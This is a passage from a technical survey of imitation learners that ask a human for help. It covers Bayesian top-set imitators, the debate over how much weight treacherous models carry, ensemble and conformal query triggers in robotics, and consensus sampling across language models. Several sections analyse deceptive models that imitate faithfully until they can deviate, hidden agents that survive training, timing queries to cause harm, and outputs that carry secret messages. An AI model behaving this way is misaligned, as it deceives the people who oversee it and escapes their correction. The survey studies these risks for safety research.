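| 10⁻³² | 10³⁰ | 10⁶⁰ |

Kosoy's rule also gives a weaker guarantee than M(a) ≤ D(a). Suppose harmless hypotheses with a total weight of 0.6 predict that a person will press a button, while the true hypothesis and those that agree with it, with a total weight of 0.3, predict that the person won't. The learner presses the button, although the person never would. Kosoy assumes that such mistakes are safe because no harmful hypothesis caused them. A quantilizer can't rely on that assumption, since it may favor the mistakes that are harmful.

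Kosoy also argued that a learner can cause harm by following different harmless hypotheses at different steps. One hypothesis might have a mechanic disconnect the old brakes and then fit new ones, while another has the mechanic leave the brakes alone and drive off. A learner that follows the first and then the second disconnects the brakes and drives off. Kosoy suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy takes a long program to describe, even given a description of the demonstrator.

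### Whether treacherous models outweigh the true one

The remaining question is how large ε/δ is. Christiano agreed that Kosoy's rule settles the query count for deterministic people, but he gave significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. A prior that favors short programs halves a model's weight for every extra bit of length. If a full model of a person takes a trillion bits, a treacherous model needs to be only 100 bits shorter, or one part in ten billion, to have 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight. Padding the shorter model with 100 useless bits could also produce about 2¹⁰⁰ different treacherous models, each as long as the full model of the person.

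Cohen's best guess was that the treacherous model is longer than the honest one. It has to predict what the person would do and also compute when to deviate, so the part that predicts the person should be shorter than the whole. Christiano answered that a short program can generate a longer one and run it, so a part can be longer than the program that contains it. A treacherous model might therefore include a compact way of deriving the person's behavior that the honest model lacks.

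Suppose every treacherous model consisted of the correct model plus some extra code, with no piece of extra code being the beginning of another. The weights of all possible additions would then sum to at most 1, so the treacherous models together would weigh at most about as much as the correct one. A ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ is therefore possible only if treacherous models can predict the person with less code than the correct model needs.

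In 2016, Christiano described a way this could happen. An honest program has to describe the physics of our world and then specify where in it the data come from, which may take many bits. Another program could describe a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve and realize that somebody may be using such a predictor. They broadcast data that match what the predictor receives, so that they can insert a false prediction later. Since they would imitate only places where a false prediction matters, their program might need fewer bits to single out the place our data come from.

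Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that if concentrating on important places saves bits, a program can do this directly, without the beings, and get the same saving while predicting honestly. They add that if the version with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives too. They also report that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the systems people will actually build. Their reply is a good reason to doubt this route to a large ratio. But it compares the lengths of programs that nobody can write down, and a misjudgment of 100 bits in a trillion would be enough to change the outcome.

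Kosoy suggested designing the prior so that every program loses little weight for specifying the location of the data. Christiano was wary because an attacker might exploit any remaining flaw. Kosoy thought most flaws would change the weights of honest and treacherous models by similar amounts.

*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (Demski, 2021) agrees with Christiano about complexity. It argues that we know of no way to prove that treacherous models need longer descriptions. If the data come from people who plan and pursue goals, an accurate model must already describe planning and goals, so a treacherous model may not need any extra description length for them.

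The number of queries also depends on when treacherous models deviate. If 1,000 of them deviate at the same step, a single answer from the demonstrator removes them all. Christiano argued that competent ones would deviate at different steps. With a billion queries and a billion such models, he said, people should expect at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity would allow. Cohen replied that the imitator compares the models' predictions before deciding whether to ask, so it catches every deviation while the correct model is in the top set. He added that using up the demonstrator's patience helps only the models that deviate later, so none gains by deviating first. Evan Hubinger thought that they might cooperate anyway.

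This dispute affects how many queries the scheme needs, not the inequality for single actions. But people may respond to a high query count by making the scheme less safe. Cohen himself mentioned that a treacherous model could wait in case the operators quietly raise α after the billionth query.

### Choosing α without knowing the prior

Another commenter on Cohen's post constructed a case where the outcome depends entirely on α. In it, 10¹⁰ policies have equal prior weight and behave exactly like the demonstrator until the demonstrator is distracted. Then all but the correct policy choose an action that kills the demonstrator. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set holds 10,000 policies. Since all 10¹⁰ are tied, the correct policy has a one-in-a-million chance of being in that set, and the imitator almost certainly kills the demonstrator without asking.

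With α = 10⁻¹¹, the top set contains all 10¹⁰ policies. The imitator asks the demonstrator at the critical moment, and the answer removes every treacherous policy. Until then, the imitator has to run ten billion policies at every step. One query is enough in this example, but a designer who doesn't know when the policies will deviate can't count on that, and with two actions the general bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about 5 × 10⁴⁴.

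The commenter added that the imitator might never discover its mistake. After the demonstrator dies, each query returns no action, so the imitator learns to predict that the demonstrator does nothing, and its predictions are then correct.

Cohen answered that setting α requires only a guess about the correct model's prior weight w, not about how often the demonstrator takes unsafe actions. But the designer can't tell from the imitator's behavior if the guess is too high. If a designer believes that w is about 10⁻⁶ and cautiously sets α to 10⁻⁹, but w is actually 10⁻¹², the bound on the chance of losing the correct model is α/w = 1,000. This guarantees nothing, since a probability is never above 1.

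A small α also doesn't determine how closely a whole run resembles the demonstrator's. Christiano asked how many queries it would take to keep the probability of a catastrophe within a factor of 1 + η of the demonstrator's. He thought the number must grow at least as fast as 1/η. Cohen believed the method could achieve such a bound but had not proved it. His closest result had a constant of about 40 and also depended on w, and he was 75% confident that this was a weakness of the proof, not the algorithm.

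### Missing models and shared mistakes

All of this assumes that the correct model is on the list. Cohen argued that this is easier to arrange for an imitator than for an agent that must model the whole world, including itself, because the imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator. Demski disagreed, because even a brain with 100 neurons, each with ten meaningfully different configurations, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, and a list that is sure to contain an exact copy would be impossible to run. Demski also objected that the correct model must never fall behind a rival that predicts well by luck. The theorem on the top set limits the risk of this to at most α/w, but if w = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, α must be below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for this bound to be useful, and the top set could then contain more than 10¹⁰⁰ models.

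To avoid exact models, Kosoy hoped to use infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis can describe only the parts of reality that the learner has the resources to model. Christiano was fairly uncertain whether this approach would work.

In practice, a designer would probably replace the top set with a group of separately trained neural networks. Demski estimates that if each training run has a 10% chance of producing a safe model, about ten runs give a high chance that at least one is safe. If the runs are independent, ten give a 65% chance, and reaching 95% takes 29. If each run's chance is one in 10,000, reaching 95% takes about 30,000 runs. Demski adds that the runs are probably far from independent, because a training method that produces one unsafe model will probably produce others. Using the group also multiplies the computation needed by the number of networks.

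Hubinger raised the same problem in the 2021 discussion. Training finds the model that is easiest to reach, and large networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Cohen conceded that the networks' errors may be correlated and said he claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

Kosoy proposed training a single network to know when to ask. It would practice on a large number of artificial environments where the true probabilities D(a) are known. A query would earn a reward of 0, and a prediction M would earn

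1 − (1 − κ) · maxₐ (M(a) + λ)/(D(a) + λ),

where κ and λ are small numbers. This reward penalizes the largest ratio directly, which is the quantity that a quantilizer needs to control. With κ = 0.1, predicting beats asking only if the largest ratio is below about 1.11. With λ = 10⁻⁶, a network that is certain of an action the demonstrator never takes loses about 900,000 points, while a perfect prediction earns only 0.1. It should therefore ask unless the chance of such a mistake is below about one in nine million.

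Hubinger objected that a network which scores well in training need not have adopted this reward as its goal. It might behave well only until it detects that training is over, for example from the date or from news that someone has solved a famous code-breaking challenge. Kosoy replied that if the real environment comes from the same distribution as the artificial ones, the network cannot distinguish them, and good performance in n artificial environments reduces the chance of failure to order 1/n. Hubinger doubted that a system could compete with ordinary ones without being able to distinguish them, because it would need access to real data. Kosoy's method therefore also depends on realizability, since the training distribution must include the real world.

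Christiano and Kosoy also disagreed about computation. Christiano expected efficient learners to run one hypothesis most of the time, so running all the plausible ones could multiply the computation by ε/δ. Kosoy answered that a treacherous model must represent both the honest prediction and the false one, so an equally efficient algorithm should be able to detect the ambiguity and abstain, though nobody in the discussion knew how to build such an algorithm.

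### Whether waiting for the human is safe

Kosoy's rule assumes that asking never turns safe behavior into unsafe behavior, an assumption Kosoy said people should question. Demski considers it the decisive weakness of any scheme that requires models to agree. Although a treacherous model cannot determine the action, it can determine when the system asks. It could make a self-driving car ask for help in the middle of an emergency maneuver, or delay the question until the human is likely to answer poorly.

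The bounds on whole histories don't cover this, because they assume fairness, and a query can change how well the demonstrator acts. A passenger who has been reading for an hour and suddenly has to steer may do worse than a driver who has been watching the road. If the delay itself causes a crash, the demonstrator would have prevented it, even though the imitator took no action that the demonstrator would have avoided.

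Even in a fair setting, the queries caused by a treacherous model can make an action up to 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator alone. But the demonstrator's answers tend to be evidence against the model, so a large influence doesn't last.

Keeping the imitator in a safe place until it stops asking doesn't solve the problem. Demski notes that two programs can agree for an extremely long time before they differ. The guaranteed waiting time grows as fast as the busy beaver function, which gives the longest any halting program of a given length can run. No program can compute this function in general, so the designers could never be sure that the last query had passed. Someone would have to be available to answer its queries for as long as the system runs.

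Christiano worried that all the cautious systems might stop and need help at once. Suppose a million systems each ask once in a thousand steps. If their queries are unrelated, about 1,000 people are enough to answer them at any moment. But if the systems share the same models and an event is unfamiliar to all of them, a million people have to be ready, perhaps during the emergency that caused the queries. Kosoy's answer was to avoid starting with so many systems and have a single AI project work out how to organize the rest.

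The scheme also controls only the imitator's outputs. One commenter noted that a harmful hypothesis might act through physical side effects of the computation, which the minimum rule doesn't cover, and Cohen agreed.

### Whether ordinary imitation is already safe enough

These costs would be hard to justify if an ordinary imitator were safe anyway. Cohen and Hutter, who designed the conservative imitator with Nanda, argue that a sufficiently advanced imitator probably would not cause human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person, and training pushes imitators to be indistinguishable from people.

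Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary, including the one about intelligent beings. Another is that an imitator that can simulate human planning contains a planner, which will find that taking over the world serves its goals. They reply that human planning is rarely so ruthless, and that computing a plan inside a simulation doesn't carry it out. They also consider a network containing a hidden agent that imitates people during training to protect itself and pursues its own goals afterwards. During training, this agent only approves the output of the part that imitates. A constant "yes" would have the same effect, so training should gradually remove the agent. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's structure.

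Their conclusion covers only extinction, not lesser disasters. It is also strongest for situations like those in the human record, which doesn't show what people do when they can think much faster than everyone else or run a million copies of themselves. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published by the organization LawZero, warns that AIs with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities could be dangerous. A perfect ratio bound would not remove that danger, because it guarantees only that the imitator resembles the demonstrator.

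If Cohen and Hutter are right, a certificate adds little when people use an imitator directly. Suppose the imitator assigns a probability of one in a billion to a catastrophic plan that a person would never choose. Drawing a thousand plans then carries a risk of about one in a million. But a quantilizer with q = 10⁻⁶ that ranks this plan first would choose it with probability one in a thousand on each draw, so the risk over a thousand draws would be about 63%.

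Cohen and Hutter consider agents that plan over the long term much more dangerous than imitators. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that a KL penalty for departing from a Bayesian imitator does not reliably restrain a capable agent that optimizes against it. An imitator can therefore be safe to run on its own but unsafe as a base distribution.

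## Experiments that trigger queries by ensemble disagreement

Roboticists were building imitators that hand over control several years before this debate, mostly to save the demonstrator's time. At each step, these systems compute a single number instead of weighing every possible model of the demonstrator. The number might be how much a handful of trained networks disagree about what to do, and the system hands over control if it crosses a threshold. This takes little enough computation to run on a physical robot, so researchers have been able to measure how often such a system asks for help and how well it performs with that help.

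### A learned predictor of the imitator's errors

DAgger has the demonstrator label every state the imitator reaches. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduces SafeDAgger, which needed far fewer labels for a car in a racing simulator. One network takes the image from a front camera and outputs a steering angle between −1 and 1 and whether to brake. Another network predicts whether this steering angle is close to the demonstrator's. When it predicts a large error, the demonstrator takes the wheel, and SafeDAgger adds only these moments to the training data.

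The limit on the squared steering error was 0.0025, which allows an error of 0.05, or 2.5% of the full steering range. At first, the error exceeded this limit on about 22% of the training images. A driving network trained only to copy recorded driving drove perfectly on three unfamiliar tracks when the error predictor could hand control to the demonstrator. The demonstrator drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger training, the network no longer needed the demonstrator's help.

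The demonstrator was a program that knew the exact position of every car and could take over instantly. A human driver would need some warning. Zhang and Cho also trained the predictor to anticipate errors one second ahead, and saw a similar trend. The limit that defines an error applies only to steering, so a failure to brake doesn't count. The predictor also takes the driving network's internal features as input instead of the image, so it can't react to a hazard that those features leave out.

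### One ensemble rule, step by step

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, replaced the error predictor with an ensemble, which is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. The networks tend to agree near their training data and drift apart elsewhere, because nothing there forces them to agree. Their rule has two limits, χ for the variance of the proposed actions and τ for the distance from the demonstrator:

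1. Each network proposes an action, and the system computes the mean and variance of the proposals.
2. If the variance is above χ, the demonstrator acts.
3. If the squared distance between the mean and the demonstrator's action is above τ, the demonstrator acts.
4. Otherwise the imitator takes the mean action.

One of the settings they tested was χ = 0.05 and τ = 0.5. With five networks and a single steering angle, the rule could work out as follows:

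| Five proposals | Mean | Variance | Demonstrator's action | Squared distance | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | Imitator |
| −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | Demonstrator |
| 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.90 | 0.64 | Demonstrator |

In the last row, all five networks are confident but wrong, and only the comparison with the demonstrator's action detects the error. That comparison requires the demonstrator to choose an action at every step, so the full rule saves no queries. The variance test alone saves queries, but it would let the imitator take the wrong action in the last row.

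Menda and colleagues cared more about making training safer than about reducing queries, and they compared the two tests by using each alone. On a simulated pendulum, the variance test kept the imitator close to states from the demonstrations. The distance test let it act in scattered and often dangerous states where its action matched the demonstrator's by chance. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the variance test produced a better imitator for the same loss of performance during training.

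They explain this by assuming that demonstrators stay away from danger, so unfamiliar states are the risky ones. The assumption fails in tasks with bottlenecks, where even an expert must pass close to failure. Menda and colleagues also concede that in familiar states the variance test permits arbitrarily large departures from the demonstrator.

### Fewer interruptions

A robot that asks for help ten times, for two actions each, takes up more of a person's time than one that asks twice for ten actions each. Each time, the person has to drop what they are doing, take control and work out what is going on. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the burden as

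B = L·C + D,

where C is the number of switches between robot and human control in either direction, D is the number of actions the human takes, and L is the time one switch costs, in units of one action. With L = 5, the ten short interventions cost 120 units and the two long ones cost 40.

Like SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger starts an intervention when a network predicts a large error. It ends the intervention only when the difference between the robot's proposed action and the human's falls below a stricter limit. The system can measure this difference directly instead of predicting it, because the human is acting. The gap between the two limits keeps control from switching rapidly between the human and the robot.

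The researchers tested both rules on a physical robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with ten trials each. The robot finished 8 of 10 trials with LazyDAgger's rule and 2 of 10 with SafeDAgger's. LazyDAgger needed more human actions (43 against 34) but far fewer switches (21 against 53), so it burdens the human less whenever a switch takes more than about 0.28 times as long as an action. Both of LazyDAgger's failures, and three of SafeDAgger's, happened because the robot didn't ask for help even though its action was far from the human's.

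*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, has the robot hand control to the demonstrator when either novelty or risk is too high. Novelty is the variance across an ensemble, as before. Risk is 1 minus a learned estimate of the chance that the robot will complete the task from its current state, with later success counting for slightly less. Measuring risk lets the robot get help in states that are familiar but difficult, such as when a ring is wedged against the peg it should slide over.

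The supervisor sets a budget instead of choosing thresholds by hand. With a budget of 1%, the robot asks when novelty or risk is higher than in 99% of the states it has visited so far. In the ring task, the actual rates were 1.15% of steps for novelty and 0.79% for risk. But the human was in control for about 20% of the steps in successful runs, because each intervention lasts until the robot's estimated risk falls below its median. A query rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts requests or the steps under human control.

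With a human available, the robot completed all 20 test runs using both novelty and risk, 18 using novelty alone and 12 using risk alone. Twenty successes in 20 runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

### Conformal prediction and what it guarantees

All of these thresholds are either hand-tuned or derived from a budget, so we can't use them to predict how often the robot will be wrong. Conformal prediction sets a threshold that makes this possible. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, which applies conformal prediction to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A language model proposes several possible next steps, and conformal prediction narrows them down. The robot carries out the step if only one remains and asks for help if there are more.

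Suppose a robot has to move a cup to a bin marked "clean" or one marked "dirty". The procedure is:

1. Collect N example scenarios from the same distribution as the ones the robot will face, and have a person mark the right option in each.
2. Give each scenario a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the error rate the designer will accept. Call this score q.
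4. In a new scenario, keep every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

With N = 80 and ε = 0.15, q is the 69th smallest score. If q is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. If the instruction is "move the cup to a bin", the model might give the two bins probabilities of 0.48 and 0.45, so the robot keeps both and asks. If the instruction specifies the dirty bin, the model might give that bin 0.9, so the robot keeps only that option and acts.

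The set contains the right option with a probability of at least 1 − ε, because a new scenario's score is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 scores if the scenario comes from the same distribution. In this example, its score is therefore at most q at least 85% of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model gives the right option low probabilities, which makes the sets larger and the robot ask more often.

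A robot's earlier choices affect the situations it faces later, so the steps of a task are not independent draws. KnowNo and its successors therefore calibrate on whole tasks and score each task by its worst step. Without this, a robot that was right 85% of the time at each of three independent steps would finish the task without an error only 61% of the time.

The guarantee is an average over scenarios and over the random choice of calibration examples, so it doesn't hold separately for each kind of scenario. If 90% of scenarios are routine and 10% are strange, the sets could contain the right option in 94% of the routine ones and 4% of the strange ones, and the average would still be 85%. If strange scenarios later became half of the total, coverage would fall to 49%.

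A designer also can't choose a tiny ε without enough calibration data. With 80 calibration tasks, the smallest ε that excludes anything is 1/81, or about 1.2%. An ε of one in a million requires 999,999 tasks. The guarantee is also additive, like the regret bounds, so it allows the robot to do something a person would never do in up to a fraction ε of tasks.

### Asking a question or asking for a correction

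KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whichever option it settles on. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops that assumption. Its robot uses a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting from random noise and gradually removing it, so repeated runs give different plans. The system draws ten plans and predicts the result of each with a learned simulator. A vision-language model then describes the results in words and judges which fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option.

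After conformal prediction, the robot responds in one of three ways. If a single plan remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm and learns from the correction. The guarantee assumes that the descriptions are accurate. Learning changes the distribution of plans, so the thresholds have to be recalibrated afterwards.

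In tests on a physical arm, people intervened for 6% of the steps when placing a cup and 5% when inserting a block. With ensemble disagreement as the trigger, these figures were 16% and 26%. Disagreement can be high when there are several good ways to grasp a cup, and the robot then asks for help it doesn't need. When instructions were ambiguous, asking questions led to three more successes in 20 trials (15 percentage points) than a version without calibration. Each question counts as a single step in the intervention rates, however long the person takes to stop and answer, so the rates probably understate the burden.

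### Adjusting the threshold while the robot works

Calibration in advance fails if conditions change. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConformalDAgger, which keeps recalibrating. It puts an interval around the imitator's proposed action and asks for help when the interval becomes too wide. Each time the human acts, the interval widens if the human's action falls outside it (a miss) and narrows if the action falls inside (a hit). For a target of 10% misses, a miss widens the interval nine times as much as a hit narrows it, so the width settles where there are nine hits for every miss.

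This needs no assumption about where the situations come from, but it guarantees only the long-run average. If errors lie between 0 and 1, the step size is fixed at 0.05 and the human's action is visible at every step, the share of misses over T steps is within 21/T of the 10% target. That is about two percentage points over 1,000 steps, but over 100 steps the share could be as high as 31%. The misses can also be consecutive. Each one widens the interval by 0.045, so up to 23 can occur in a row before the interval covers every possible error.

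The interval changes only when the human acts. In the experiments, the human stepped in without being asked at a random 20% of steps, which gave the system evidence that something had changed. If the interval started narrow and nobody stepped in, a robot with a fixed threshold would never ask and so would never get evidence that it was wrong.

Zhao and colleagues compared ConformalDAgger with an ensemble method on a physical arm running a diffusion policy. The demonstrator first wiped a whiteboard in straight lines and later switched to zigzags. After the switch, ConformalDAgger asked for much more help and learned a clearer zigzag, while the ensemble method asked only slightly more often. The ensemble method measured the spread of three actions drawn from the same policy, so it wasn't a true ensemble. That spread partly reflects how varied the demonstrations were, rather than gaps in what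 the policy had learned.

### Monitors for vision-language-action models

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 concerns vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. These models are expensive to retrain, so researchers usually leave them unchanged and add a monitor. The monitor in *SAFE* (2025) computes a failure score at each step. If the score crosses a threshold set by conformal prediction, the robot aborts the task or a human takes over.

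Some of these models output movements as tokens, as language models do with text. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a monitor that uses each token's uncertainty, and how it changes over time, to decide when to ask for help. The monitor was most reliable when trained on detailed labels, though coarser labels were a workable substitute. Conformal prediction was useful only as a baseline, and the paper concludes that models which act over long periods need methods designed for them. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) gives more weight to uncertainty when the movement is erratic, because averaging over all tokens can hide one very uncertain movement among many confident ones.

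A flow-based robot policy turns random noise into an action by moving it along a learned velocity field. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares the velocities that ensemble members predict along the way, rather than only their final actions, to estimate how far the members' whole distributions diverge. An ensemble multiplies the compute needed to train and run a large model, so *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) instead trains small add-on networks that estimate uncertainty from a single model's internal features.

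A conformal threshold in these systems can limit false alarms without limiting missed failures. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets its threshold using successful runs on familiar tasks. If the designer allows 5% of those runs to cross it, the method guarantees that at most about 5% of new successful runs on the same tasks will trigger a false alarm. A score unrelated to failure would satisfy the same guarantee and miss about 95% of failures.

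The limit on false alarms also depends on conditions staying the same. *SAFECAST* (2026) changes the data used to train and calibrate a SAFE monitor so that the monitor works better when the scene or the wording of the instruction changes. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two scores crosses its threshold. This catches more failures, but if each score gives false alarms in 5% of runs, the two together may give them in up to 10%.

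An alarm also has to come early enough. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) distinguishes when the score crosses the threshold from when the robot makes an obvious mistake or gets stuck. A human can prevent the mistake only if the handover takes less time than the gap between the two. π0, one of the models in the FailureSpot tests, plans 50 movements at a time and makes five before planning again, so a monitor that checks only new plans may be five movements late.

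Failure is also the wrong thing to detect for an imitator, because a ratio bound concerns whether a person would have acted the same way, and these monitors predict only whether the robot will complete its task. A robot that knocks over a vase and then delivers the cup may count as a success, even if a person would have avoided the vase.

### Query rates and the human's workload

The table gives the main measured results. Success rates are for runs in which the robot could get help. The percentages for the fabric, ring and cable tasks come from the published counts of human and robot actions.

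| Experiment | Trials | Success | Share of steps under human control | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving, SafeDAgger (Zhang and Cho) | 3 tracks, up to 3 laps each, with and without traffic | All laps | 7% without traffic, 11% with it (a program, not a human) | Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly |
| HalfCheetah, EnsembleDAgger (Menda and colleagues) | 100 repetitions per setting | Scores only | Not reported | Variance test beat distance test |
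| Folding fabric, LazyDAgger (Hoque and colleagues) | 10 | 8/10 | 48% | SafeDAgger: 2/10, 24% |
| Simulated ring on peg, ThriftyDAgger (Hoque and colleagues) | 20 | 20/20 | 20% | SafeDAgger: 17/20, 20%; LazyDAgger: 11/20, 12%; human decides: 20/20, 14% |
| Routing a cable, ThriftyDAgger (Hoque and colleagues) | 15 | 15/15 | 2% | Human decides: 15/15, 4% |
| Simulated cup, demonstrator changes goal, ConformalDAgger (Zhao and colleagues) | 5 random seeds, 15 rounds each | Distance from demonstrator only | About 60% just after the change | EnsembleDAgger: about 30% |
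| Placing a cup (Yuan and colleagues) | 40 | 15 points above uncalibrated version on ambiguous instructions | 6% | Human decides: 10%; EnsembleDAgger: 16% |
| Inserting a block (Yuan and colleagues) | 40 | Reported as a chart | 5% | Human decides: 6%; EnsembleDAgger: 26% |

These rates are not comparable across tasks, and a low rate is not always good. When the demonstrator in the cup simulation changed goals, the imitator needed to ask more often. In the fabric task, the robot that asked for fewer human actions usually failed.

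"Human decides" refers to HG-DAgger, in which a person watches the robot and takes over whenever they see fit. *Diff-DAgger* (2024) notes that this requires constant one-to-one attention, which is hard to provide for many robots at once. The percentages do not include the time spent watching.

The ThriftyDAgger paper measured the supervisors' workload directly. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots that had to put rings on pegs, and played a memory card game when no robot needed help. On average, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session and the person found 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 3.0 tasks and 17.7 pairs with SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger interrupted people 7.9 times per session, less than once per completed task, while SafeDAgger interrupted them 22.1 times, about seven times per completed task.

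With HG-DAgger, people watched all three robots and did not play the game, yet the robots completed only 5.1 tasks. People also reported more frustration and mental effort than with ThriftyDAgger. So, at least with several robots, having the robots ask can work better than having a person watch for problems.

Even with ThriftyDAgger, people spent about 51% of the session operating a robot. At that rate, one person could handle at most about six robots, and fewer if several needed help at once. The robots also stood still while they waited for help. The LazyDAgger paper assumes that the task can pause during a handover, which is reasonable for folding fabric but not for driving on a motorway.

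### When every network makes the same mistake

Ensemble disagreement is a sign that the demonstrations don't settle what to do. Agreement is less informative because, as Hubinger argues, networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike.

The cup simulation by Zhao and colleagues shows that an ensemble's members can agree on a wrong prediction. The demonstrator moved a cup to one location for several rounds, then switched to another, but an ensemble of three networks still predicted the old location. The researchers used an interval of three standard deviations on either side of the ensemble's prediction, which would contain 99.7% of outcomes if errors were normally distributed with that spread. At worst, this interval missed the demonstrator's action 100% of the time, whereas ConformalDAgger's intervals missed it at most 40% of the time. With the ensemble, interventions rose only to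 about 30% of steps, from the 20% at which the human already intervened at random.

The networks were right about the demonstrator's old behavior, so this experiment doesn't measure how often ensembles share errors about a demonstrator who stays the same. In that case, the ensemble and ConformalDAgger performed similarly. But when the demonstrator changed, the networks received no signal that the old demonstrations no longer applied, and their agreement looked the same as it would have if they had been right.

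Networks can also share an error because of how they represent actions. Suppose a driver avoids an obstacle by steering fully left (−1) half the time and fully right (+1) the other half. A network trained to output one steering angle with minimal squared error learns the average, 0. With enough data, all five networks in an ensemble learn to steer straight at the obstacle, and the variance of their proposals is close to zero. Menda and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the demonstrator mostly has one preferred action in each state. A quantilizer can't rely on that assumption because it needs a demonstrator with several options to choose from.

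Diffusion policies avoid this particular mistake because they can represent both options, but they can still share errors about rare actions. The initial training data for the ring task contained 2,687 actions. If a person does something harmful once in a million actions, the chance that it appears in that data is about 0.3%. Hoque and colleagues train each member of their ensemble on a different random resample of the demonstrations, but resampling can't add an action that the demonstrations don't contain. The probability that the networks assign to a missing action depends on what they share, such as their design and training method.

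If the action's correct probability is one in a million and all five networks give it 0.01, they overstate it 10,000 times with no disagreement. Disagreement is a poor guide even when most of the networks are right. If four networks give the correct probability and the fifth gives 0.01, the average is about 0.002, which is 2,000 times too high. The variance is only 0.000016, which is easy to miss next to ordinary disagreements about common actions. Taking the lowest of the five probabilities would give the correct value in this second case.

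A threshold also makes the query probability θ either 0 or 1. When disagreement is above the threshold, the human acts, and the ratio of the system's action probabilities to the human's is exactly 1 if the handover doesn't affect how the human acts. When disagreement is below the threshold, the imitator acts with its full distribution, and the rule doesn't limit how much that distribution overstates the probability of a rare action.

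## Sampling only where several language models agree

Taking the lowest probability that any network in an ensemble gives an action avoids overestimating the action's probability, as long as at least one network is right. This rule suits language models well because they give a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as they write. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the model's probability of writing that answer. The answer can be a whole plan, which is what a quantilizer needs to sample.

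*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) combines several models when some of them may be unsafe and nobody knows which. It uses the probabilities the models give to each output, because some harms can't be found by inspecting the output. A long program may contain a hidden security flaw, and an ordinary picture of a horse may encode a secret message. The probabilities can still reveal such a picture, because the model that encoded the message gives the picture a much higher probability than the other models do. If two models give an answer nearly the same probability, the answer is acceptable as long as either model is safe, because the safe one would have produced it about as often.

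### One round at a time

The method uses k models, a number s of models to treat as safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. For each prompt it does the following:

1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws an answer y from it.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. It accepts y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers, divided by the average of all k.
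4. If it doesn't accept y, it starts again. After R failed rounds, it abstains.

With s = 1, each round returns y with the smallest probability that any of the k models assigns to it. The chance of drawing y is the average of the k probabilities, and the chance of then accepting it is the smallest probability divided by that average, so the average cancels when the two are multiplied.

Suppose one model would almost never write a harmful plan and another writes it half the time:

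| | Plan A | Plan B | Harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.6 | 0.4 | one in a million |
| Second model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of drawing the plan | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Chance of accepting it once drawn | 0.67 | 0.67 | four in a million |
| Chance that the round returns it | 0.3 | 0.2 | one in a million |

The sum of the smallest probabilities over all possible answers is the models' overlap. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never give the same answer. With s = 1, the overlap Z is also the chance that a round returns anything at all. The method therefore abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, and it returns each answer with

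(1 − (1 − Z)^R) / Z

times the smallest probability that any model gives it. This factor is at most R, because there are only R chances to return the answer, and it is also at most 1/Z. With an overlap of 0.2, the numbers are:

| Rounds allowed | Chance of abstaining | Ratio to the smallest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 2.44 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 4.46 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 4.99 |
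| No limit | 0 | 5 |

A single round gives the same kind of sub-distribution as Cohen and colleagues' minimum rule, but uses a fixed group of models instead of the top set. Further rounds turn abstentions into answers but raise the ratio.

### The guarantee for any number of safe models

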